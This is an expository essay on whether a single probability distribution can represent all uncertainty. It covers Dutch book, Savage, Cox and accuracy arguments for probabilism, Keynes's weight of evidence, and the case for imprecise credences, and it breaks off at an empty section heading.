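# Whether probability can represent all uncertainty: imprecise probabilities, fuzzy sets and how to decide with them

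## What one probability distribution says about uncertainty

Probability theory is the standard mathematical account of uncertainty. On the view that dominates philosophy and economics, a rational agent has a degree of belief in every proposition she can entertain, these degrees form a single probability distribution, and she picks the action with the highest expected value under that distribution. Doubts about this view go back at least to 1854, when George Boole wrote that the strength of an expectation, considered as an emotion, has no numerical standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a modern version of the worry. If someone's degree of belief that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 is 0.75, why not 0.75001? Critics have proposed replacements including sets of distributions, belief functions, possibility measures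 and fuzzy sets, which philosophers, statisticians, engineers and computer scientists now use. Whether anyone needs them depends on what a single distribution can express.

### States, credences and gambles

The machinery starts from a set of states, which are the ways the world could be. Exactly one of them is actual. An event (philosophers usually say "proposition") is a set of states, namely those in which it is true. A throw of a die has six states, and "the die lands on an even number" is the event containing 2, 4 and 6. A probability function p gives every event a number, subject to three axioms, which Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, lists as follows:

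- p(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
- p(Ω) = 1, where Ω is the set of all states.
- p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) whenever A and B cannot both occur.

Most of the trouble comes from the last axiom, additivity. An event and its negation cannot both occur, and together they cover every state, so p(A) + p(not-A) = 1. An agent must therefore give the negation whatever probability she withholds from the event.

The probability axioms don't specify what the numbers measure. They may be chances, which are objective tendencies, such as a coin's tendency to land heads, or credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. A precise Bayesian holds that a rational agent's credences form one probability function, and that the agent updates it by conditioning on what she learns. If she learns E and nothing more, her new credence in A should equal her old p(A | E), which is p(A and E) / p(E).

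The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, with credence 0.6 in rain. Add a barometer to the story and there are four states, with credences that might run like this:

| | Barometer falling | Barometer steady |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| No rain | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The top row sums to 0.6, as it should. If the walker finds the barometer steady, her credence in rain drops to 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.3.

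Her two options are gambles. A gamble is an option whose payoff, measured in utility, depends on which state is actual. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 in every state, since she stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it gives her 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. Before she looks at the barometer, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so she should take it. Once she knows the barometer is steady, the expected utility of leaving it rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should go without.

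This calculation depends on how far apart the utilities are, as well as their order. If the payoffs were 4 for taking the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking free and dry, the outcomes would be in the same order as before. But at the original credence of 0.6, leaving the umbrella would now be worth 4.4 and taking it only 4. Only changing the unit or zero point of the utility scale, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of options.

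A bet that pays 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of p(A). If an agent maximises expected utility, her preference between two such bets at the same stakes shows which event she thinks more likely.

### Two coins and a man of middling height

An agent who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of 1/2 in heads. Suppose she also has a second coin, and knows only that its chance of heads is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. If she is a precise Bayesian, she still needs a single credence in heads, which she gets by averaging the possible chances, weighted by how credible she finds each. If she has no reason to favour heads over tails, her weights are symmetrical and the average is 1/2, so a bet on heads is worth the same to her with either coin. For example, if she thinks the second coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8 and finds the two equally credible, her credence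 is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Betting on the fair coin involves risk, because the outcome is uncertain but its probability is known. Betting on the other coin involves ambiguity, because the probabilities are themselves unknown or only partly known. Statisticians make a related distinction between aleatory uncertainty, about how a chance process will turn out, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of one statistical approach, illustrates this distinction with a collection of dice. Each die has its own probability distribution, which describes the aleatory uncertainty. Doubt about which distribution is correct is epistemic, and according to the review, ordinary probability cannot accommodate it. Dubois, in *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures*, makes the same criticism by comparing a die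 that has been tested many times with a new one that has never been thrown. A precise Bayesian would probably assign a probability of 1/6 to every face of both dice.

This complaint is easy to overstate, because a single distribution does distinguish the two coins once we consider more than one toss. For the fair coin, the probability of two heads in two tosses is 0.25. For the coin whose chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, it is the average of 0.04 and 0.64, which is 0.34. So after one head, the agent's credence in another stays at 0.5 for the fair coin but rises to 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68 for the unknown one. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, discusses a similar pair of urns and accepts that a Bayesian's beliefs about their contents differ, as does how easily further draws would change those beliefs, but replies that this has no bearing on which urn she should bet on. That seems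 right for a single bet on the next draw. It is less clearly right if she can watch a few draws before betting, because she can learn from draws from the unknown urn but not from the known one.

The third case looks similar, but the doubt is about a word. Everyone agrees that a man is 180 centimetres tall, but not whether that makes him "tall". Someone pressed for a number might well say 0.5, even though there is nothing left to find out about the man. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* treats ordinary vagueness of this sort as a kind of indeterminacy in what words refer to, such as whether "rich" applies to certain moderately rich people. Enough tosses would reveal the unknown coin's bias to any desired accuracy, but measuring the man more accurately would not settle whether he is tall. The two kinds of doubt can also occur together, as when a witness reports that the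 thief was "tallish" and nobody has measured him.

### How much evidence, and which way it points

The two coins seem to differ in how much the agent knows about them. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave this idea its classic treatment in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). For Keynes, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between the evidence for it and the evidence against it. New evidence can shift that balance either way, but in both cases, Keynes wrote, "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called this quantity, which increases with new evidence, weight. Metaphorically, weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability measures the difference.

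Keynes describes two urns. One contains black and white balls in equal numbers. In the other, the proportion is unknown, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is 1/2 from either urn, but the weight of evidence behind it is greater for the urn with the known proportion.

Keynes used an example to show that more evidence can widen a distribution, so weight cannot be measured by how concentrated the distribution is. Suppose a quantity may be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, with 5 the most probable, and further evidence rules out 6 and 7. The weight has increased, but the remaining possibilities may be more spread out than before. Keynes also denied that a conclusion of high weight is more likely to be right than one of low weight, since both probabilities are correct relative to the evidence available. He did not offer a scale for weight. Two bodies of evidence can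 be compared when one includes the other and adds something relevant to it, but otherwise they often cannot be compared at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on imprecise probabilities points out that evidence can balance because there is hardly any of it, or because there is plenty and it conflicts. The entry separates both cases from specificity. Learning that a coin's bias towards heads is 2/3 is specific, while learning that it lies between 2/3 and 1 is not. A specific claim can still be vague, as "about 2/3" is, and an unspecific one can have exact limits, as "between 2/3 and 1" does. Peden (2018) warns that some writers use "weight of evidence" for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and that lawyers typically use it for what Keynes would call the balance.

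### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who disagree about the coins are often answering different questions. One is whether a single distribution can describe everything that matters about a state of uncertainty, including how much evidence supports it. Another is whether a rational agent's beliefs should take the form of a single distribution. A third is whether the answers to these questions change what the agent should do.

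The answers about belief and decision can differ, so Hill splits Bayesianism into a thesis about each. Keynes thought weight was real and distinct from probability, but he found it hard to think of a clear case in which it should affect a choice, and he was unsure that the idea had "much practical significance". The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets, whose approach Dubois describes, proposed representing belief by something other than a probability function and converting it to one when it is time to bet. Under this approach, an agent has different beliefs about the fair coin and the unknown coin but can still bet identically on them. Conversely, an agent might have a credence of exactly 1/2 in heads for both coins, reject the rule of maximising expected utility, and prefer to bet on the fair one. Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem made this sort of preference famous.

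Expected utility theory has separable parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to the theory, lists them as a utility function, a probability function and a rule for combining the two. A critic can therefore challenge the probability function while keeping the utilities, or accept both functions and challenge the rule.

Psychology is only marginally relevant here. Plenty of people don't have credences that obey the probability axioms, and don't maximise expected utility either, but that doesn't settle what a rational agent would do.

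### Beliefs that are hard to read and beliefs that are indeterminate

Suppose the agent with the unknown coin says her credence in heads is "somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6". She might mean that she has a definite credence but can't tell exactly what it is, just as someone might know their weight only to the nearest few kilos. Or she might mean that no single number is her credence. The philosopher Isaac Levi long insisted that these are different conditions.

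In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) called a credence "imprecise" if it has a definite value that the agent, or whoever is questioning her, cannot determine exactly. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 then lists the candidates for that one value. He called a credal state "indeterminate" if the agent treats several probability functions as permissible for calculating expected utility, in which case there is no single hidden value to find. Precise Bayesians have never denied that people are poor at introspection, and Levi complained that they kept mistaking claims of indeterminacy for admissions of that failing. He thought that even a superhuman reasoner, with perfect memory and complete self-knowledge, should sometimes have indeterminate credences, and that declining to name a number could come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence did not warrant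 one.

The distinction affects behaviour. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) gives an example that carries over easily to the unknown coin. One gamble pays 55 on heads and loses 45 on tails. A second has the same payoffs with heads and tails swapped. Refusing both pays 0. If x is the agent's credence in heads, the heads gamble has an expected utility of 100x − 45 and the tails gamble 55 − 100x. Refusing is strictly better than the heads gamble only if x is below 0.45, and strictly better than the tails gamble only if x is above 0.55.

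Suppose she is offered the gambles on separate occasions, with no change in what she knows about the coin. If she has a single credence, whether or not it can be identified, she cannot consistently think it better to refuse both times. If her credence is indeterminate over the whole range from 0 to 1, as in Levi's version, she may refuse both times, because some of the probabilities she allows favour refusing heads and others favour refusing tails. When all three options are offered together, refusing is impermissible under both Levi's rule and the precise Bayesian's, because the two gambles' expected utilities always add up to 10, so at least one gamble is worth 5 or more.

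Most researchers now use "imprecise probability" for any representation of belief that gives an event a range of probabilities instead of one number, including the cases Levi called indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this usage back at least to the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*.

### The main positions

Precise Bayesians hold that a rational agent has one probability function, however little evidence she has. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) is one of the more recent defences of this view. Imprecise probabilists say she may instead have a credal set, a set of probability functions that together represent her belief state. Some of them require a credal set when the evidence is too slight to justify anything sharper, a position that Mahtani attributes to James Joyce.

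Other theories drop additivity from the start. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed belief functions, which measure how far the evidence supports an event, so an agent who knows nothing about a coin can assign 0 to both heads and tails. Possibility theory treats an event as exactly as possible as its most possible state, and measures the event's certainty separately, by how far its negation falls short of full possibility. In fuzzy set theory, things belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1, an idea that applies primarily to cases like the man of 180 centimetres. Dubois also uses fuzzy sets to represent missing information, taking the degrees to show which states are more possible than others.

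## The case that one distribution is enough

Precise Bayesians have several arguments that any sensible measure of uncertainty is a probability. *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000), by the statistician Dennis Lindley, covers most of them, starting with measurement. We measure a length by comparing it with a standard. Lindley's standard for uncertainty is an urn of N balls, R of them red, from which someone draws one at random. If you find rain exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball, your uncertainty about rain is R/N. These fractions are proportions of balls, so they add and multiply as probabilities do.

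Lindley thinks R exists even if it is hard to find, just as we believe the moon is some definite distance away even if we have no idea how to measure it. A critic can accept that a quantity may exist even when we don't know how to measure it, and still doubt that R does. An agent with the unknown coin might think heads more likely than red when 10 balls in 100 are red, less likely when 90 are, and have no opinion when 45 or 55 are. Most arguments for precise credences include a premise that rules out having no opinion in such cases.

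### Sure losses

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the Dutch book argument in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the walker has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth $0.60 to her, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. She buys both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so she gets back $1 and loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

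If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker would buy the two tickets from her for $0.80 and collect $1. The same argument gives additivity in general. When A and B cannot both occur, a ticket on A plus a ticket on B pays the same as a ticket on "A or B", so a bookmaker can profit from any difference in price. De Finetti also proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss for someone whose prices obey the axioms.

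The walker could avoid the loss by refusing to bet. Defenders usually answer that the bets only reveal an inconsistency she already had, since she values the same sure dollar at $1.20 when it comes as two tickets. This is a better argument than the threat of losing money, though it assumes that two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate prices. The threat isn't very convincing on its own because, as the philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out, a benevolent bookmaker could use the same prices to guarantee her a profit, by buying both tickets from her for $1.20.

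The most important premise here is that every event has a fair price, at which the agent would buy or sell a ticket. The case with two credences of 0.4 depends on it. If she would buy either ticket for at most $0.40 but sell it for no less than $0.60, nobody can make a Dutch book against her. Walley built his theory of imprecise probability on one-sided prices of this kind. The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *Why Not Bayes* that anyone who assumes fair prices already assumes the probability axioms. Over many similar bets, buyers and sellers do equally well only if the price matches the frequency with which the event occurs, and frequencies obey the axioms automatically. That seems right about repeated bets. For a single bet, the fair price is an assumption about the agent's attitudes, which she may not have.

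### Savage's axioms

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts from preferences among acts and does not mention probabilities or prices. An act, for Savage, assigns an outcome to every state. His seven postulates say roughly the following:

1. **Ordering (contested).** Of any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, which is completeness. Her preferences are also transitive.
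2. **The sure-thing principle (contested).** If two acts have the same outcomes whenever E is false, her preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
3. She ranks outcomes the same way whichever event occurs.
4. If she would rather bet on A than on B for one prize, she would rather bet on A for any other prize.
5. She is not indifferent between all outcomes.
6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing either act's outcome on any one of them would not reverse her preference.
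7. A technical condition extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

Savage proved that an agent who satisfies all seven postulates chooses as if she were maximising expected utility under a single probability function, and that no other probability function fits her preferences. The sure-thing principle makes the likelihood comparisons behind her bets additive, and the sixth postulate ensures that events can be divided finely enough to turn those comparisons into numerical probabilities.

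Lindley defends a related principle with an example about the next person to come through a door. It would be odd to think a white woman more likely than a white man, and a non-white woman more likely than a non-white man, but a woman less likely than a man. But the example concerns someone who has already made these comparisons, while completeness requires that people always be able to make them.

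One defence of completeness is that the agent has to choose something. But choosing an act doesn't show that she prefers it, or even that she is indifferent between it and the alternatives. If she were indifferent between a bet on the unknown coin and a sure $40, she should prefer a sure $41 to the bet. If she doesn't, she seems to have no definite ranking of the bet and the $40.

The sure-thing principle looks hard to deny, because outcomes that two acts share give no reason to prefer either one. Critics answer that shared outcomes can still matter in combination with the others. In Ellsberg's best-known case against Savage, for instance, they give one act known odds of winning.

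Transitivity has attracted less criticism, though the usual defence of it is weaker than it looks. Norton illustrates this defence with someone who prefers apple pie to cherry, cherry to apricot and apricot to apple. If she pays $1 each time she trades for a pie she prefers, after three trades she has her original pie and $3 less. Norton objects, following Patrick Maher, that a sensible person would foresee the later trades and decline.

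### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox wanted an argument without bets or preferences. In 1946 he supposed that an agent's belief in V, given U, is a real number, Bel(V | U), and that these numbers satisfy two conditions:

- Bel(not-V | U) = S(Bel(V | U)) for some function S, so belief in a proposition fixes belief in its negation.
- Bel(V and V′ | U) = F(Bel(V′ | V and U), Bel(V | U)) for some function F, so belief in a conjunction depends only on belief in one part, and belief in the other part given the first.

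For probabilities, S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. Cox assumed only that S and F were smooth, and concluded that Bel must be a probability function or a rescaling of one.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) that these conditions are not enough when there are finitely many states. Cox's proof needs F to be associative, meaning that F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). An agent can calculate her belief in a conjunction of three propositions in two ways, and the results have to agree. This shows only that F is associative for triples of values that her beliefs actually take, and with finitely many states there may be few of these.

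Halpern's example has twelve states. He starts with an ordinary probability function and shifts a tiny amount δ between two of the states, but only when the agent conditions on a set containing both of them and a particular third state. The altered beliefs still satisfy both of Cox's conditions, with S(x) = 1 − x and a smooth, increasing F. If F were associative, these two values would have to be equal:

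- F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19
- F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

They aren't, so no rescaling can turn Halpern's beliefs into probabilities.

The mathematician Jeff Paris had already given a rigorous proof, but with the extra assumption that the agent's conditional beliefs come arbitrarily close to every triple of numbers between 0 and 1, which no finite set of states can satisfy. Halpern's follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, acknowledges that Cox noticed the need for associativity and simply assumed it. It also considers adding irrelevant events, such as tosses of a fair coin, until there are enough values. Halpern finds all the repairs rather strong, but the coin tosses seem fairly harmless, since almost anyone can imagine tossing a coin, and Savage relied on a similar device. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) derives probability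 for finite problems from different premises, without a density assumption like Paris's and without requiring at the outset that all plausibilities be comparable.

Halpern's other point matters more for the dispute about imprecise credences. Representing belief by a real number assumes completeness again, because for any two events the agent must either believe one more strongly or believe them equally. Cox's condition on negation isn't neutral either, since someone who uses Shafer's belief functions will deny that support for an event fixes support for its negation. There may be no evidence for either.

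A further objection is that Cox's theorem assumes classical logic. The philosopher Mark Colyvan (2004), in *The Philosophical Significance of Cox's Theorem*, argues that this assumption prevents the theorem from showing that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, by which every proposition or its negation is true. This law may not hold for "he is tall" when the man is 180 centimetres. In a later paper, which Fourcultures' *Being Vague about Risk Assessment* quotes, Colyvan says that "no adequate defense of classical logic in domains employing vague predicates is possible".

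Many philosophers of vagueness would reject that claim. Even if Colyvan is right, a Bayesian can change the logic and keep much of the probability theory. Weatherson's *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2003) generalises the axioms so that each logic has its own class of probability functions. In intuitionistic logic, "A or not-A" is not a logical truth, so an agent's credences in A and not-A can add up to less than 1. This preserves the Bayesian approach but gives up one of the rules Cox was trying to justify.

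### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

De Finetti was uneasy about using bets to measure belief, because an agent's prices might depend on what she expected her opponent to do. He therefore gave a second argument, in which she states a number for each event and is penalised according to whether it occurs. If she states x, the penalty is (1 − x)² when the event occurs and x² when it doesn't. This penalty is now called the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 because existing ratings gave weather forecasters a reason to report something other than their best judgement.

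If an agent has a credence of p in rain and reports x, her expected penalty is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which is smallest when x = p. The score is strictly proper because she does best to report her actual credence, whatever it is. More generally, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the expected penalty calculated with any probability function is lower for that function than for any alternative. Plain distance from the truth is not strictly proper. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain would have an expected penalty of 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x = 0.6 − 0.2x, so she would do best to report that rain is certain.

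The walker with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a Brier score of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 either way. They are more accurate in every state, so they dominate hers.

A diagram shows why this always happens. The agent's credences in rain and no rain are the coordinates of a point. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the Brier score is the squared distance from the agent's point to the truth. Credences that sum to 1 lie on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the agent's point is off this line, moving it straight towards the line brings it closer to both ends. Once it is on the line, it can only get closer to one end by moving away from the other.

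Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that the result holds for any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, not only squared error. Under any such rule, some alternative dominates a set of credences exactly when those credences allow a Dutch book.

Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, objects that requiring a measure of accuracy to be strictly proper builds in the conclusion. Changing the exponent in the Brier score from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 undoes the proof. The effect is easier to see with an exponent of 3 and a race between three horses. An agent with a credence of 1/3 in each horse scores (2/3)³ + 2 × (1/3)³ = 0.370 whichever horse wins, where lower is better. With a credence of 0.414 in each horse, she would score 0.343, so the probabilistic credences do worse in every state than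 credences that add up to 1.24.

The philosopher James Joyce developed the usual defence of strict propriety, which is that any probability function might be the right one to have. An agent could know, for example, that the three horses' chances really are equal. A measure of accuracy should not give her a reason in advance to abandon credences that match known chances. This requirement is reasonable, but someone who doubts that all evidence warrants probabilities need not accept that the measure must favour probabilities everywhere.

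### Lindley's theorem and the charge of circularity

Lindley had an argument in 1982 that does without strict propriety. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, sets out its assumptions. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each proposition. No rational credences are dominated. Certain truth and certain falsehood each have a single admissible value, and the penalty varies smoothly with the number stated. Let f′(x, 1) and f′(x, 0) be the rates at which the penalty changes with x when the proposition is true and when it is false. Lindley proved that if nothing dominates an agent's numbers, the following transformation turns them into probabilities:

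P(x) = f′(x, 0) / (f′(x, 0) − f′(x, 1))

With the Brier score, P(x) = 2x / (2x + 2(1 − x)) = x, so the numbers are already probabilities. With an exponent of 3, P(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²), which turns 0.414 into 1/3. The agent who gave each horse 0.414 was therefore using probabilities in an unusual notation, which makes the example with cubes much weaker.

How much Lindley's theorem proves depends on what the numbers mean. Molinari reports the philosopher Michael Titelbaum's suggestion that if only comparisons such as "more likely than" are real, Lindley has shown that every rational agent is probabilistic. If the numbers describe something more than comparisons, a credence of 0.414 really differs from one of 1/3, and the theorem shows how much more one must assume to get the probability axioms themselves.

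Either way, the theorem counts against some alternatives to probability. A possibility measure can give heads and tails the maximum value of 1 each, and no transformation that maps certainty to 1 can make those values add up to 1, as probabilities must. Lindley therefore declared possibility theory and fuzzy logic "out". But the theorem assumes that an agent states one number per proposition. It doesn't apply to someone who states a lower and an upper probability, and whether her beliefs can be scored fairly is a separate question.

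Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, makes the same objection to all proofs that beliefs or degrees of support must be probabilities. Such proofs are deductive, so their premises must be at least as strong as their conclusion. Since that conclusion is not a logical truth, the premises must already contain it implicitly, and attempts to justify them only move the problem back a step.

As a general complaint, this would count against every valid argument, because the premises of a valid argument always entail its conclusion. People still learn from valid arguments, since they may accept the premises before noticing what follows. Norton is more persuasive about particular premises. Someone who doubts that every event has a fair price, or that any two beliefs are comparable, gets no independent reason to change her mind from a proof that assumes what she doubts. Norton thinks Bayesian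 methods work very well where the facts support them, as when a physical theory supplies the chances, and he objects only to treating them as universal.

Recent work has tried to rely on weaker premises. Ajalloeian, in a 2025 article in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, agrees that strict propriety makes the standard accuracy arguments question-begging and offers an improved version of Lindley's argument instead. He concludes that a representation of uncertainty is admissible if and only if a transformation determined by the agent's scoring rule makes it probabilistic. Pettigrew, in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, keeps strict propriety but drops the assumption that total inaccuracy is a sum over propositions. Molinari extends Lindley's theorem to several non-classical logics, which partly answers Colyvan's objection. Pruss, however, argues that someone who has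 already found a way to avoid Dutch books with non-probabilistic credences also has plausible replies to the accuracy arguments. He concludes that these arguments give some evidence for probabilism, "but not very much".

### Weight of evidence with a single distribution

Lindley also made a more practical argument in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), where he issued the challenge that whatever an alternative method can do with uncertainty, probability can do better. He reworked examples from fuzzy logic and belief functions using probabilities. Weight of evidence is a good test of the challenge because it is what critics most often say a single distribution leaves out.

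A precise Bayesian represents it with a second-order probability, which is a distribution over the possible chances of heads. The beta distributions are convenient for this. Beta(a, b) gives a chance x a density proportional to x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1). Her credence in heads is a/(a + b), and each head she sees adds 1 to a and each tail adds 1 to b. Beta(1, 1) gives every chance the same density. If she starts there and sees 500 heads and 500 tails, she reaches Beta(501, 501), which is concentrated around 1/2.

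| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(501, 501) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, after one head | 0.667 | 0.5005 |
| The same, after ten heads in a row | 0.917 | 0.505 |
| Initial credence that the next two tosses are both heads | 0.333 | 0.2502 |

Seeing one head changes the first agent's credence a lot and the second's hardly at all. Philosophers, following Brian Skyrms, call this stability under new evidence "resilience". The second agent's credence is much more resilient, and on this view that resilience is what she gained from her thousand tosses.

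Resilience also affects what an agent should do. Suppose she can win $1 by calling the next toss correctly, and can pay to watch one toss first. With Beta(1, 1), she should call whichever side she sees. This raises her chance of winning, by her own estimate, from 1/2 to 2/3, so watching is worth almost 17 cents. With Beta(501, 501), watching is worth about a twentieth of a cent. Keynes struggled to find a case in which weight should affect a choice, and the decision whether to gather more evidence looks like one.

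Resilience is not quite the same as Keynes's weight, though. Suppose the agent with Beta(501, 501) learns that a prankster may have swapped her coin, with probability 1/2, for one about which she would have a flat distribution. She now has more relevant evidence, but her credence is less resilient, because one head would take it to about 0.58, the average of 0.5005 and 0.667. A precise Bayesian can represent this case, but she can't infer the amount of evidence from the stability of a single credence.

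For a single bet on the next toss, only the average of the second-order distribution matters, as with the unknown coin. A bet that pays w on heads and l on tails has an expected utility of mw + (1 − m)l, where m is the average chance of heads, so the distribution's spread has no effect. A third-order distribution, over which second-order distribution is correct, averages out in the same way. According to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, the subjectivist view therefore makes what the economist Frank Knight called risk and uncertainty indistinguishable. A precise Bayesian would say that this is correct for a single bet, and that paying extra for known odds is a mistake.

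This leaves open where the second-order distribution comes from. Beta(1/2, 1/2), Beta(1, 1) and Beta(2, 2) are all symmetrical and give a credence of 1/2 in heads on the first toss. After one head, they give credences of 0.75, 0.667 and 0.6 in heads on the next. Some Bayesians look for a rule that picks out the correct starting distribution, though Norton thinks any such rule is arbitrary. Others, including Lindley, treat the choice as personal. On either approach, an agent who knows nothing about the coin must have an exact view of how much one toss should change her credence.

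## The case for sets of probabilities

Supporters of imprecise probability think that some evidence is too poor to justify any exact credence. Elga, who argues against them, gives an example. A stranger approaches you in the street and pulls three things out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? You have no statistics about what such people carry and no symmetry between the possibilities, so credences of 18%, 54% and 91% all look arbitrary.

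A shortage of evidence doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Elga points out that you have hardly any evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet your credence should clearly be close to 50%. Nor would more computing power help in the bag example, where someone with your evidence and unlimited computing power would seem no better placed to choose between 54% and 55%.

Precise Bayesians admit that real people lack exact credences, but they treat having them as an ideal. The philosopher Mark Kaplan thought this was the wrong ideal. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he complained that an agent with an exact credence in every hypothesis is "not giving evidence its due". An agent pressed for a number might say 0.8, but she would have no reason to say 0.8 instead of 0.79. For Kaplan, exact credences are the right ideal only for someone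 whose evidence is ideal, such as a gambler who knows a coin's bias.

Scott Sturgeon and James Joyce tie belief to evidence more closely. Sturgeon holds that the two must match in character, so sharp evidence calls for a sharp attitude and fuzzy evidence for a fuzzy one at best. Joyce says an agent should keep every credence function that her evidence does not rule out, so that the spread of those functions reflects how indefinite the evidence is. Sturgeon's rule is stronger than necessary, because imprecise credences can be reasonable even if they match the evidence only some of the time.

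A subjectivist such as de Finetti can answer that you may pick any number your evidence allows. Elga also notes that requiring exact credences doesn't mean requiring everyone with the same evidence to have the same ones. These replies address the question of which number is correct, but not Kaplan's complaint, because someone who settles on 54% still can't say what is wrong with 55%.

### Suspending judgement

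Charles Peirce, Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman tended to suggest that it is sometimes rational to make no probability judgement at all. Levi, following Henry Kyburg, preferred to say that the agent in such cases makes an indeterminate probability judgement. On either view the agent can suspend judgement, and it is not obvious that a precise Bayesian can.

The philosopher Franz Huber proposed a way to measure the difference. Take the lower probability of A, the smallest probability the agent allows it, as the degree to which her evidence supports A. The evidence is then silent on A to the degree

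1 − (lower probability of A + lower probability of not-A).

If an agent allows any credence in heads from 0.2 to 0.8, heads and tails each have a lower probability of 0.2, and the remaining 0.6 measures how much her evidence leaves undecided. For a precise Bayesian, the two probabilities always add up to 1, so the remainder is always 0. A precise Bayesian also always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable, because if one side has an expected value of e, the other has −e. Someone who has suspended judgement may want to decline both sides.

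The usual reply is that a credence of 0.5 is suspended judgement. More generally, an agent with no evidence should choose the distribution with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible. This works for a coin, but for the bag the result depends on how she lists the possibilities. "Toothpaste" gets 1/2 if the alternative is "something else", and 1/3 if the alternatives are "a sea creature" and "anything else". Jon Williamson, who defends maximum entropy, accepts that the answer depends on the choice of language, and argues that this choice encodes some of our evidence. That may be true in a science with well-tested categories, but we have no such categories for what is in the bag.

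In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler raises a similar problem for quantities. Suppose suspending judgement about a quantity means treating intervals of equal size alike, which requires a uniform distribution. Suppose also that anyone who suspends judgement about X should suspend it about 1/X, which describes the same thing in other terms. No single distribution can meet both conditions.

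The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is ice in clouds, which stays up for less time the faster it falls. Suppose a crystal has one kilometre to fall, at between 1 and 2 kilometres an hour, so it takes between 30 and 60 minutes. With a uniform distribution over speeds, the probability that it falls faster than 1.5 kilometres an hour, and so takes less than 40 minutes, is 1/2. But with a uniform distribution over times, the probability that it takes less than 40 minutes is 10/30, or 1/3.

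If X is uniform between 1 and 2 and Y = 1/X, then Y is at most y exactly when X is at least 1/y. For y between 1/2 and 1, this has probability 2 − 1/y. Differentiating gives Y a density of 1/y², which falls from 4 at y = 1/2 to 1 at y = 1.

A precise Bayesian could instead use a density proportional to 1/x, which has the same form for X and 1/X. The probability that the crystal lands within 40 minutes is then about 0.415 on either description, but she can no longer treat equal intervals alike. The set of all distributions meets both of Chandler's conditions, because every distribution over speeds corresponds to one over times. But this set rules out nothing, and an agent who starts from it has trouble learning anything.

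Modellers run into this problem whenever they choose a uniform distribution for convenience. Bradley (2019), in *Imprecise Probabilities*, quotes a warning from the engineers William Oberkampf and Jon Helton that combining such distributions can make extreme results look very improbable. For instance, if two independent quantities are uniform between 0 and 1, their product exceeds 0.81 only about 2% of the time. But if we know only that each lies between 0 and 1, both could be above 0.9 every time.

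### No preference either way

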